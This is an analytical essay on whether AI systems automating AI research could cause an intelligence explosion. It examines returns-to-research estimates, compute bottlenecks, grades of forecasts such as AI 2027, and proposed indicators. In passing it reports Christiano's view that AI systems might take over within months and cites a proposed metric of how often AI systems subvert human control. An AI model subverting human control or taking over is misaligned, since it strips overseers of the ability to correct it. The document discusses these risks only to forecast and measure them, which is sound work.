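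The figure for software efficiency is the most uncertain part of the sum. In a review of the evidence, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list published estimates from 2.5-fold a year to tenfold. They do not all measure the same thing, since some cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from text, and others cover every stage. Putting them into Ho and Whitfill's formula gives:

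| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | r if compute grows as before | r if compute is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.00 | 0.66 |

Raising the yearly software improvement from 3-fold to 3.5-fold changes the forecast from slowing to accelerating progress. In the last column, software would have to improve more than thirtyfold a year to reach the threshold, and no published estimate comes close to that. How the model treats compute therefore matters more than the exact rate of software progress.

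### Can AI researchers make up for a shortage of compute?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer the title's question from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between compute and employees from 2014 to 2024. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a company tends to increase its compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. A high σ means that companies can easily substitute compute for employees, or the reverse.

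| σ | Effect of fixed compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | More labour can make up for it | λ above β, so r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | It weakens the feedback, as in Ho and Whitfill's sum | λ times the labour share above β |
| Below 1 | It sets a ceiling on research input | β below 0 |

The last condition holds only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. A constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

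Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From 27 yearly observations, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which suggested that compute and labour could easily substitute for each other. But the companies were also training much larger models. If researchers can only learn what they need from experiments close to the size of the largest models, the relevant price is that of one such experiment, which rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu used frontier-scale experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

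The same 27 observations therefore support opposite forecasts. It is impossible to tell from the data which version is right, partly because Whitfill and Wu had no figures on research compute. They assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, a ratio that one news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments in advance, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues' review includes another estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs.

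The more optimistic estimate is not very secure either. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, and compute becomes a bottleneck when σ is below 1. They nonetheless describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to their main results.

The underlying disagreement is about how better software affects the number of experiments companies can run. Eth and Davidson point out that if developers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. More efficient software would then make up for the fixed number of chips, provided experiments stay the same size. But if companies use the same gains to train more capable models, and experiments have to grow with those models, the number they can run stays the same.

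Researchers may be able to avoid large experiments by extrapolating from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, being able to learn from experiments a thousandth of the size is like having a thousand times as much experimental compute, but this one-time gain does not change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI systems would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

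Long training runs are a related obstacle, but Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of every efficiency gain to shorten them. With a thirtyfold gain, for example, developers could train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. Eth and Davidson expect the obstacle to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

### Other weak points in the model

Some of the errors bias r in a known direction. Researchers at AI companies borrow ideas from outside, such as residual connections, a design feature of language models that owes a lot to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would lower the measured growth in research input and raise r. If input had grown at 0.9 a year instead of their 1.15, their estimate would rise from 0.96 to 1.2. Nobody knows how much outside research to include, since much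 of it has no bearing on language models.

Their calculation also assumes that software has improved at a constant rate. They call the evidence for this quite weak and suspect that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, sped up progress. Stockfish is an example of how inaccurate the shortcut can be when growth is uneven.

Jones designed his equation for economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. It doesn't limit how many people can usefully work at once, so with λ = 0.6, a billion times as many researchers would make progress about 250,000 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many excellent researchers could not achieve infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an equation in which the current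 quality of the software limits how much progress additional researchers can add. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), he argues that such limits could delay an explosion even after companies have automated research. Trammell's equation is more realistic, but Ho and Whitfill note that it is harder to estimate.

The model also ignores how good AI researchers are and counts only their number. An unlimited number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would achieve very little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore treats two effects of progress separately: AI systems do more research per unit of compute, and they take over some tasks that only people could do before. But its model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it cannot settle the main dispute.

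### The experiments so far

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have already got most of what they can from existing data, and they call for experiments. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements each group finds. If groups with little compute did nearly as well as the others, that would be evidence that compute is less of a bottleneck. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones, and measuring how much progress comes from better data. Tests at the frontier would be difficult because they need enough compute for a frontier training run. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that the plan was feasible, and suggested studying what prevents AI systems from doing the tasks of AI research.

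Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of compute budgets. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed one among the studies they want AI companies to carry out. They suggest cheaper versions, such as giving teams different amounts of AI labour, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

There has been more work on whether improvements depend on scale. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Hans Gundlach and others found in 2025 that pretraining methods had improved by 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. This is bad news for a software explosion, because some of the best improvements may need ever larger training runs to be of any use. In an extreme version of the idea, capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T as

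$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If T stays at 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A further has no effect until there is more compute.

Cunningham and colleagues also give another possible explanation for the finding. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would work well at large scale. With a fixed amount of compute, they or their AI systems might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some university laboratories already do. Both explanations fit the measurements, and only research under a long-lasting compute limit could show which is right.

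In July 2026, a team including Cunningham published a test by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that a community of programmers competes to train as fast as possible. The team compared what people and agents achieved for the same money. From interviews with contributors, they estimated that each 1% of additional speed cost about $2,500 when people did the work. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but almost stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run, apparently because they had run out of easy improvements.

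That is direct evidence of what happens when AI labour increases, and it counts against an explosion with the agents of mid-2026. But the test covers only one small task, and the curve for the agents comes from a single run. Better agents might also find improvements that these ones missed, so the test needs to be repeated with each new generation.

### The September 2026 calculation

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the feedback is already strong enough. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute. The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

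$$\underbrace{r}_{\text{research to software}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_{R,C}}_{\text{capability to research}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_{C,A}}_{\text{software to capability}} > 1$$

They set r at 1, because software efficiency, staff and compute had all roughly tripled each year. For capability they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. The relationship between training compute and ECI gives 6.5 for the last quantity, if better software has the same effect as more compute. The remaining quantity, the increase in research effort from each additional ECI point, must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

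Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index (6.5 × ln 2). With r at 1, research effort has to double for the next doubling to come just as quickly. That requires each point to raise research effort by about 15%, which roughly doubles it over 4.5 points, and progress slows down if the increase is smaller.

They then looked at what companies have actually gained. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that a recent model makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

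$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as they acknowledge, because it comes from the engineers' own estimates. It also covers only labour, and research needs experiments too. Correcting for either problem would make the estimated feedback even weaker.

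Other corrections could reverse the conclusion. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate in their review, r becomes about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, which is below the observed 9%. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. If the first eight points made engineers only 10% more productive in total and the other eight accounted for the rest, each of the later points would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold even with r at 1. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out because they did not know how much money was involved. Including it would raise the growth rate of research input and so lower r.

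A result above the threshold would not guarantee an explosion either. AI systems might improve only some parts of the training process, and Thorstad's point about bottlenecks would then apply. Progress would speed up, then stall until the systems could improve the other parts. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and someone measuring during it would overestimate the long-term feedback. If the result is below the threshold, a slower acceleration is still possible, in which AI companies spend their rising revenue on more chips.

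### How good are these as indirect checks?

These studies test a premise that Yudkowsky and Good did not quantify. An r of 0.27, as in the American economy, would have been strong evidence against a software explosion. But most of the results are too imprecise to change many minds. Suppose the true value is either 0.7 or 1.3, and a study reports 0.96. If the errors in such studies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4, this result favours 0.7 over 1.3 by a Bayes factor of only about 1.2. If researchers could reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, the same result would give a Bayes factor of 11.

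More data would reduce that error only if the researchers are using the right model. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of 0.96 and 0.32 come from the same data but rest on different assumptions about compute. The trial of compute budgets would therefore be more useful than another estimate of r from published papers. It could show which assumption is closer to the truth before AI systems do most of the research, although a trial on small models would not show whether the result holds at larger scales.

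Erdil and colleagues also tested their model by fitting it to the first 80% of the Stockfish record and predicting the rest. This is the closest test in this work to scoring a climate projection. A model in which research input affects progress did better than one without this effect, by a Bayes factor of about 16. However, they chose the 80% cut-off so that the fitted part would include a sudden jump in 2020, and a chess program is very different from a language model. For language models, outsiders have only an average rate of progress and rough guesses about spending. A similar test would need a yearly record of software efficiency, research staff and experimental compute, which the AI companies have not published.

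## How forecasts of AI self-improvement have fared so far

Researchers cannot yet measure the feedback from AI progress to AI research well enough to say whether it would cause an intelligence explosion. But forecasters have also given dates and described the years leading up to an explosion in some detail, so readers can now check some of their predictions against what happened.

### The dates that Good and Vinge gave

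Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and Vinge expected that by 2023 people would have the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence. Both dates passed without such a machine.

If Good's phrase meant a 60% chance, he gave a 40% chance that the machine would not be built in time, and it wasn't. A sceptic who gave the machine a 5% chance would have given that outcome 95%. The result therefore favours the sceptic by a Bayes factor of about 2.4 (95/40). This is mild evidence, and it concerns only how hard the first machine is to build.

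Vinge's miss is harder to score because he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist by 2023, not that the intelligence itself would. If a company builds a superhuman system in 2028 by scaling up methods from 2023, his defenders could argue that the means existed on time.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether a single AI project could improve its system so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. They later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Neither argument depended on a date, but the two men expected different developments on the way to powerful AI.

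Hanson began with UberTool, an imaginary company with a set of tools for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who wanted his team to use its tools to build better ones. The team publicly demonstrated the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing, in 1968, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds would be any different.

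Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but did not change their brains, whereas an AI system could redesign the part of itself that does the designing.

| | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Since 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Many firms that trade with and learn from one another | Quite possibly one project | Several companies, close together |
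| What makes it capable | Accumulated knowledge and many small improvements | A few deep insights into architecture | General learning methods, trained on enormous amounts of human writing |
| Likeliest route | Copies of scanned human brains | AI that people design | Machine learning |
| Pace | Fast growth spread across an economy | A sudden local jump once AI improves itself | Steady gains over many generations of models |

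Hanson has done better on competition. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Hanson had listed conditions that would keep competitors close, including leaks of information and designs that depend on many small choices, and AI companies do learn a great deal from one another. He did worse on the route to advanced AI, which he expected to come from copying human brains, since nobody has come close to copying one.

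The evidence on architecture is mixed, and both Yudkowsky and Hanson can cite some of it. AlphaGo Zero succeeded without any human games, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that a simple design can replace accumulated knowledge. Hanson replied that one game is little evidence about a system that has to do everything. Language models also offer support to both sides. Almost all their knowledge comes from text that people have written, as Hanson would expect. Yet one general design learns law, chemistry and programming from that text, while Cyc, a database of hand-entered facts that Hanson had praised, never came close to matching that range.

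The gradual progress since 2008 is evidence against the view that a single little-known project would suddenly pull ahead. It is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's central claim, because he expected a sudden jump in capability only after AI systems were improving themselves.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, took up Hanson's side of the argument and proposed a way to test it. According to SSC Podcast (2022), he predicted that world output would double over a full four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

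To double in four years, the world economy would have to grow about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Christiano reasoned that very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years, and would already speed up growth a lot. He also argued that the two sides disagreed mainly about what would happen before superintelligence. If so, observers could find out who was right before an explosion happened.

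Yudkowsky doubted that output would give such a warning. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates why with a hypothetical AI system whose effective IQ triples every year. One year's growth from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while a later year's growth from 66 to 200 transforms society, so almost all the consequences arrive at once even though the rate of progress never changes.

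The test could therefore go against Christiano even if AI develops smoothly, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose that everything else grows by 3% a year and the AI part grows at a constant, much higher rate. World output first begins to double within a year when the AI part reaches a certain size:

| Growth of the AI part | Its size at that moment, relative to the rest | Growth of world output over the previous four years |
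|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 97% | 119% |
| Tenfold a year | 12% | 26% |

Christiano is right in the first row, where output has already doubled over four years, and wrong in the second, where it has not, even though AI grew at a perfectly steady rate in both. The test usefully measures how suddenly the economy changes, but it is a poor guide to how suddenly AI changes.

Christiano's old test, whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, remains open, though perhaps not for long. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon and thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. If a one-year doubling began in January 2028, output would need to have grown by more than 80% in 2027 for a four-year doubling to come first. Christiano's recent expectations are therefore hard to reconcile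 with a four-year doubling coming first, unless AI systems become extremely powerful without output rising much.

The two men also bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school pupils. Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky won, but at those odds the result favours his view by a Bayes factor of only about 2. Christiano's supporters can also point out that a DeepMind system had come within a point of gold the year before, so the 2025 result hardly looks like a sudden jump.

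That reply is reasonable, but it also shows how easily either side can interpret a result to fit its view. One reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that after any event, somebody can find a measure, a group and a period for which progress looks like a straight line. To avoid this, a gradualist has to name the measure beforehand, as Christiano did with world output.

### Expert panels and AI benchmarks

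Larger groups thought the same Olympiad result unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. The institute later scored the tournament's near-term questions and found that both groups had also underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The specialists were less wrong, which is some reason to trust them more on AI, but not much reason to trust their estimates of extinction risk, which those tests don't measure.

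Forecasters do not always underestimate progress. In a survey about 2025, participants expected the best year-end score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix faults in real software, to be 88%, but it was 81%. However, they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* suggests that overshooting on benchmarks gives forecasters as a whole little reason to change their views.

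Bolder individual predictions often failed. Elon Musk expected that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. It also marks as false a 60% forecast that in the same year an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

### How the AI 2027 forecast was built

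The most detailed scenario with dates is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a forecast in 2021 called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the earlier forecast highly but lists some errors. The United States restricted chip exports to China and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy well before he expected, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not materialise.

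*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which automates coding by March 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this pace was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Lifland accepted that adding detail makes a story less likely to come true, but thought specific hypotheses were still worth having.

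Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, explain how they got from automated coding to superintelligence. They assumed no increase in training compute, so this is a forecast of a software explosion:

1. They defined four milestones, starting with a "superhuman coder" that does the coding in AI research as well as the best engineer, but faster and in many copies.
2. They estimated how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without help from AI.
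3. They estimated how much AI systems would multiply the speed of software progress at each milestone.
4. They ran a simulation in which that multiplier rises steadily between milestones.

| Milestone | Median date | Multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
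| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 | – |

The multiplier of 5 is much lower than the gain in coding, which they estimate at about a hundredfold, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. At a constant multiplier of 5, four years of work would take about ten months. In the simulation, it takes about four months because the multiplier rises towards 25 over that time.

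These medians are very uncertain. The 80% interval for the 95 years of human work runs from 2.4 years to a million, and the one for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. If automated coding arrived on schedule and superintelligence took another seventy years, the outcome would still fall within the second interval. The forecast makes clear what the forecasters believed, but very few outcomes could refute it. In December 2025 they added a warning that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

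### titotal's criticism

The team used a separate model to forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. It extrapolated the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long criticism of this model, especially of one of its curves.

On that curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes five months, infinitely many doublings take

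$$\frac{5}{1 - 0.9} = 50 \text{ months}$$

wherever the curve starts. titotal objected that the data then have little influence on the answer. Suppose that a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of 1,000 hours:

| | Starting from 1 hour | Starting from 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes five months | 50 months | 80 months |
| Each takes 10% less time than the last | 33 months | 41 months |

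Making today's systems sixty times worse delays the result by 30 months in the first row but by only 8 months in the second. titotal also showed that a graph the team had shared did not match the model.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who had discussed the criticism privately with titotal, accepted the error in the graph. They defended the accelerating curve by arguing that an AI system able to do any task a person can do would have no finite time horizon, so the trend must bend upwards at some point. This is a fair argument that the curve will bend, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

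They replaced the model at the end of 2025. By August 2026 they were giving most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because people disagree strongly about the shape of the time horizon curve (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Lifland had never fully trusted the old model. Its median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he had moved his own to 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

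Another blogger, nostalgebraist, thought that the model would only persuade people who already expected an explosion soon. He had similarly warned, about a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that an elaborate model can depend on one or two guesses. His warning proved correct, according to a retrospective by Scott Alexander that a reader quoted under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and on the price of compute, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold gain and 200% to a 243-fold one, so her forecast was too slow. Her estimate came mainly from a paper about an old image classifier, for which researchers had already found most of the easy improvements.

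### Grading the scenario

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It expressed each result as a percentage of the pace the scenario predicted, and put the overall pace at roughly 65%.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
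| When its valuation reached $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Its lead over other companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Most of the descriptive predictions were on pace. AI agents could handle errands such as booking travel, but few people used them, and coding agents changed how programmers worked. The graders admitted that some of these predictions were easy. For example, companies already had written rules for their models' behaviour when the scenario came out.

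The overall figure depends heavily on how the graders combined the results. They averaged by category because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned compute. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The time horizon progressed at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from their 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace shown on the faulty graph that titotal had criticised.

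The score for how much AI speeds up research is the hardest to interpret. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, an *AI 2027* author said the 17% figure was so low mostly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting level. Suppose the team believed in early 2025 that AI made research 20% faster, and forecast 40% by the end of the year. It then learned that the true starting figure was 5%, and measured 20% at the end of the year. The speed-up grew almost as much as forecast, but measured against the original estimate it did not grow. Actual progress was slower than forecast, but not as slow as the score suggests.

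*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside reader's assessment, was more favorable. It estimated that events were running about a month behind the scenario, since nearly everything predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. They had also removed old predictions about benchmarks and compute, so only part of the increase reflects faster progress. They thought the early 2026 chapter, on automated coding, had been very accurate. They called the mid-2026 chapter "more of a miss" because it had China merging its AI projects and making compute a top priority, and China had apparently done neither.

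### The revision of November 2026

The scenario's takeoff fills 2027, beginning about 21 months after publication and ending after 33. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after about 32 months and end after 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. This calculation assumes that the pace stays at 65%, which was in doubt within a few months.

The team's own timelines had already lengthened during 2025. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues went much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), forecasting that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI, though METR would not have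 been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. The team calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such an acceleration a probability below 4%. They took this as evidence that AI is progressing faster than they had thought, but it is also evidence against the model. If a rival model had given the acceleration a 20% probability, the Bayes factor against theirs would be at least 5. One of their new forecasts still uses the same model, restricted to the simulated futures that fit METR's estimate, and its median date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027. That date deserves little confidence because it rests on a small fraction of the simulations from a model that had just predicted badly. Their simpler extrapolations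 mostly fall between mid-2027 and mid-2028 and do not have this problem, though several rely on the same METR estimate or on companies' reports about themselves.

thezvi shared their alarm but not their forecast, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also wondered why it had taken METR's report to change people's minds when the companies had been describing a similar pace for months.

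### Why a good score proves little about the explosion

A reader of *sorenj's Shortform* noted that the world was "still in the part of AI 2027 that was easy to predict". The first year's score, whether 65% or 100%, therefore cannot show whether Kokotajlo's forecast is better than that of someone who expects progress to level off in 2028 or automated research to run short of compute.

Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but pointed out that the two need not go together. A forecaster can expect rapid gains on every benchmark and still think human-level AI is far off because she doubts that benchmarks measure what matters. Epoch AI identified this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI systems.

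METR's estimate is more informative than the earlier scores because it concerns the feedback itself. Someone who thought, as Chollet did, that AI would join in research without changing its pace much should have found a 1.7-fold acceleration very unlikely. The estimate counts against that view much more strongly than it favours an explosion over a shorter burst of progress, since both begin with an acceleration.

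Some forecasts can be checked soon. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined that prediction precisely enough for events to contradict it, then gave it a probability of about 6%. The AI Futures Project has forecast a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. If one is built, the time taken to reach the next step can provide the first direct check on the *Takeoff Forecast*. If none is built by then, the project will have missed its date, but its claim about what such a researcher would set off will remain as untested as Good's.

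## Which observations would tell the views apart

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed-door workshop held in July 2025 about what would happen as AI systems took over more of the work of AI research. CSET at Georgetown University hosted the workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants with strong views mostly fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the disagreement in advance, because each camp could explain contrary evidence in a way that fit its own view.

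### Four models of automated research

Participants often talked past one another because they had different ideas of how automation works. Toner and colleagues describe four models:

- **Explosion.** AI systems do a growing share of the research. At first they make it perhaps 20% more productive, later ten times, then a hundred and a thousand times. Hard tasks delay them only briefly, because faster progress soon makes those tasks easy too.
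- **Fizzle.** AI systems take over the research in the same way, but the results are too small for the improvements to keep compounding, and capabilities level off fairly early.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI systems automate some tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, but not others, such as devising whole research programmes. The remaining tasks set the pace.
- **Expanding pie.** Whenever AI systems take over a task, people find that further progress needs some new kind of work that only people can do. Progress may be very fast, but people stay central to it.

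Once AI systems do the research, the result is an explosion if the returns to research, r, are above 1, and a fizzle if not. In the Amdahl's law and expanding pie models, AI systems never do all the research, so the feedback always depends partly on people. But all four models begin in much the same way, with AI systems doing more of the work and research speeding up. AI companies are roughly at that stage now, which is why much of the current evidence fits every model.

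In mid-2025, leading AI models still struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress can take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can blame the software that connects the model to the computer and predict that the models will catch up as soon as it improves.

Evidence of success also fits both views. One camp thinks each newly automated task will help automate the next. The other thinks AI systems are taking over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so rapid progress on those only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. Sceptics will treat review as a limit on further progress, while believers will expect Claude to automate it next.

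### How much an observation should count

Neither camp is unreasonable, but both can overestimate how much a striking result supports them. If someone initially gives an intelligence explosion a 20% probability, an observation with a Bayes factor of 1.2 raises it to 23%, and a factor of 6 raises it to 60%.

Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, provide about as much evidence as one with a ratio of 6 (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). But such observations are seldom independent. For example, if Claude writes more code, leads more projects and runs as more agents at once, these are largely three measurements of the same change.

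### The Georgetown indicators

Toner and colleagues propose fourteen indicators in three groups. The first group covers broad abilities that AI systems would probably need in order to do most AI research: completing tasks that take people months, handling "messy" tasks, and learning new facts and skills while working. A messy task has vague instructions, depends on a lot of context or on other people, and has no simple measure of success. If AI systems kept improving at coding but not at messy tasks, that would support Amdahl's law. Good progress on messy tasks would remove an objection to the explosion model, but it would be equally consistent with a fizzle.

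The second group tests AI research skills at four levels: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and directing a whole research programme. Full automation requires the top levels, but Toner and colleagues knew of no tests for them and warned that there may be little data about them until shortly before full automation. They suggested measuring how long AI systems take to move from one level to the next instead. If AI systems needed two years to get from the first level to the second and one year to reach the third, the fourth might be close. That would be a guess from two intervals, and nobody knows whether the levels are evenly spaced.

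The third group consists of signs inside the companies:

| Indicator | What it could show |
|---|---|
| How a company divides its research spending | Whether managers trust AI systems to design experiments |
| Hiring and layoffs | Which jobs the company expects to automate soon |
| Size and difficulty of the tasks people delegate to AI | How often people still have to check or step in |
| Kinds of work researchers do | Whether new human tasks keep appearing, as in the expanding pie |
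| Gap between internal and released models | How much progress the public cannot see |
| Speed at which training methods improve | Whether automation is speeding up progress |
| Researchers' own impressions | Where AI systems still need people |

Most of these indicators measure how far automation has gone, but the camps disagree mainly about what automation will lead to. The most useful exception is how fast training methods improve. Hiring data could mislead, because in a very fast takeoff AI systems might take over the staff's work before employment figures changed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes other measures, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert human control.

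### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of this kind, the R&D Automation Index. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3 the AI system does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reported that 26% of its research in August was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the August research was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

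The dramatic increase is consistent with all four models. If such a rise were 90% likely under the explosion model and 75% likely under the others, the Bayes factor would be 1.2, and someone who initially gave the explosion model a 20% probability should raise it only to 23%.

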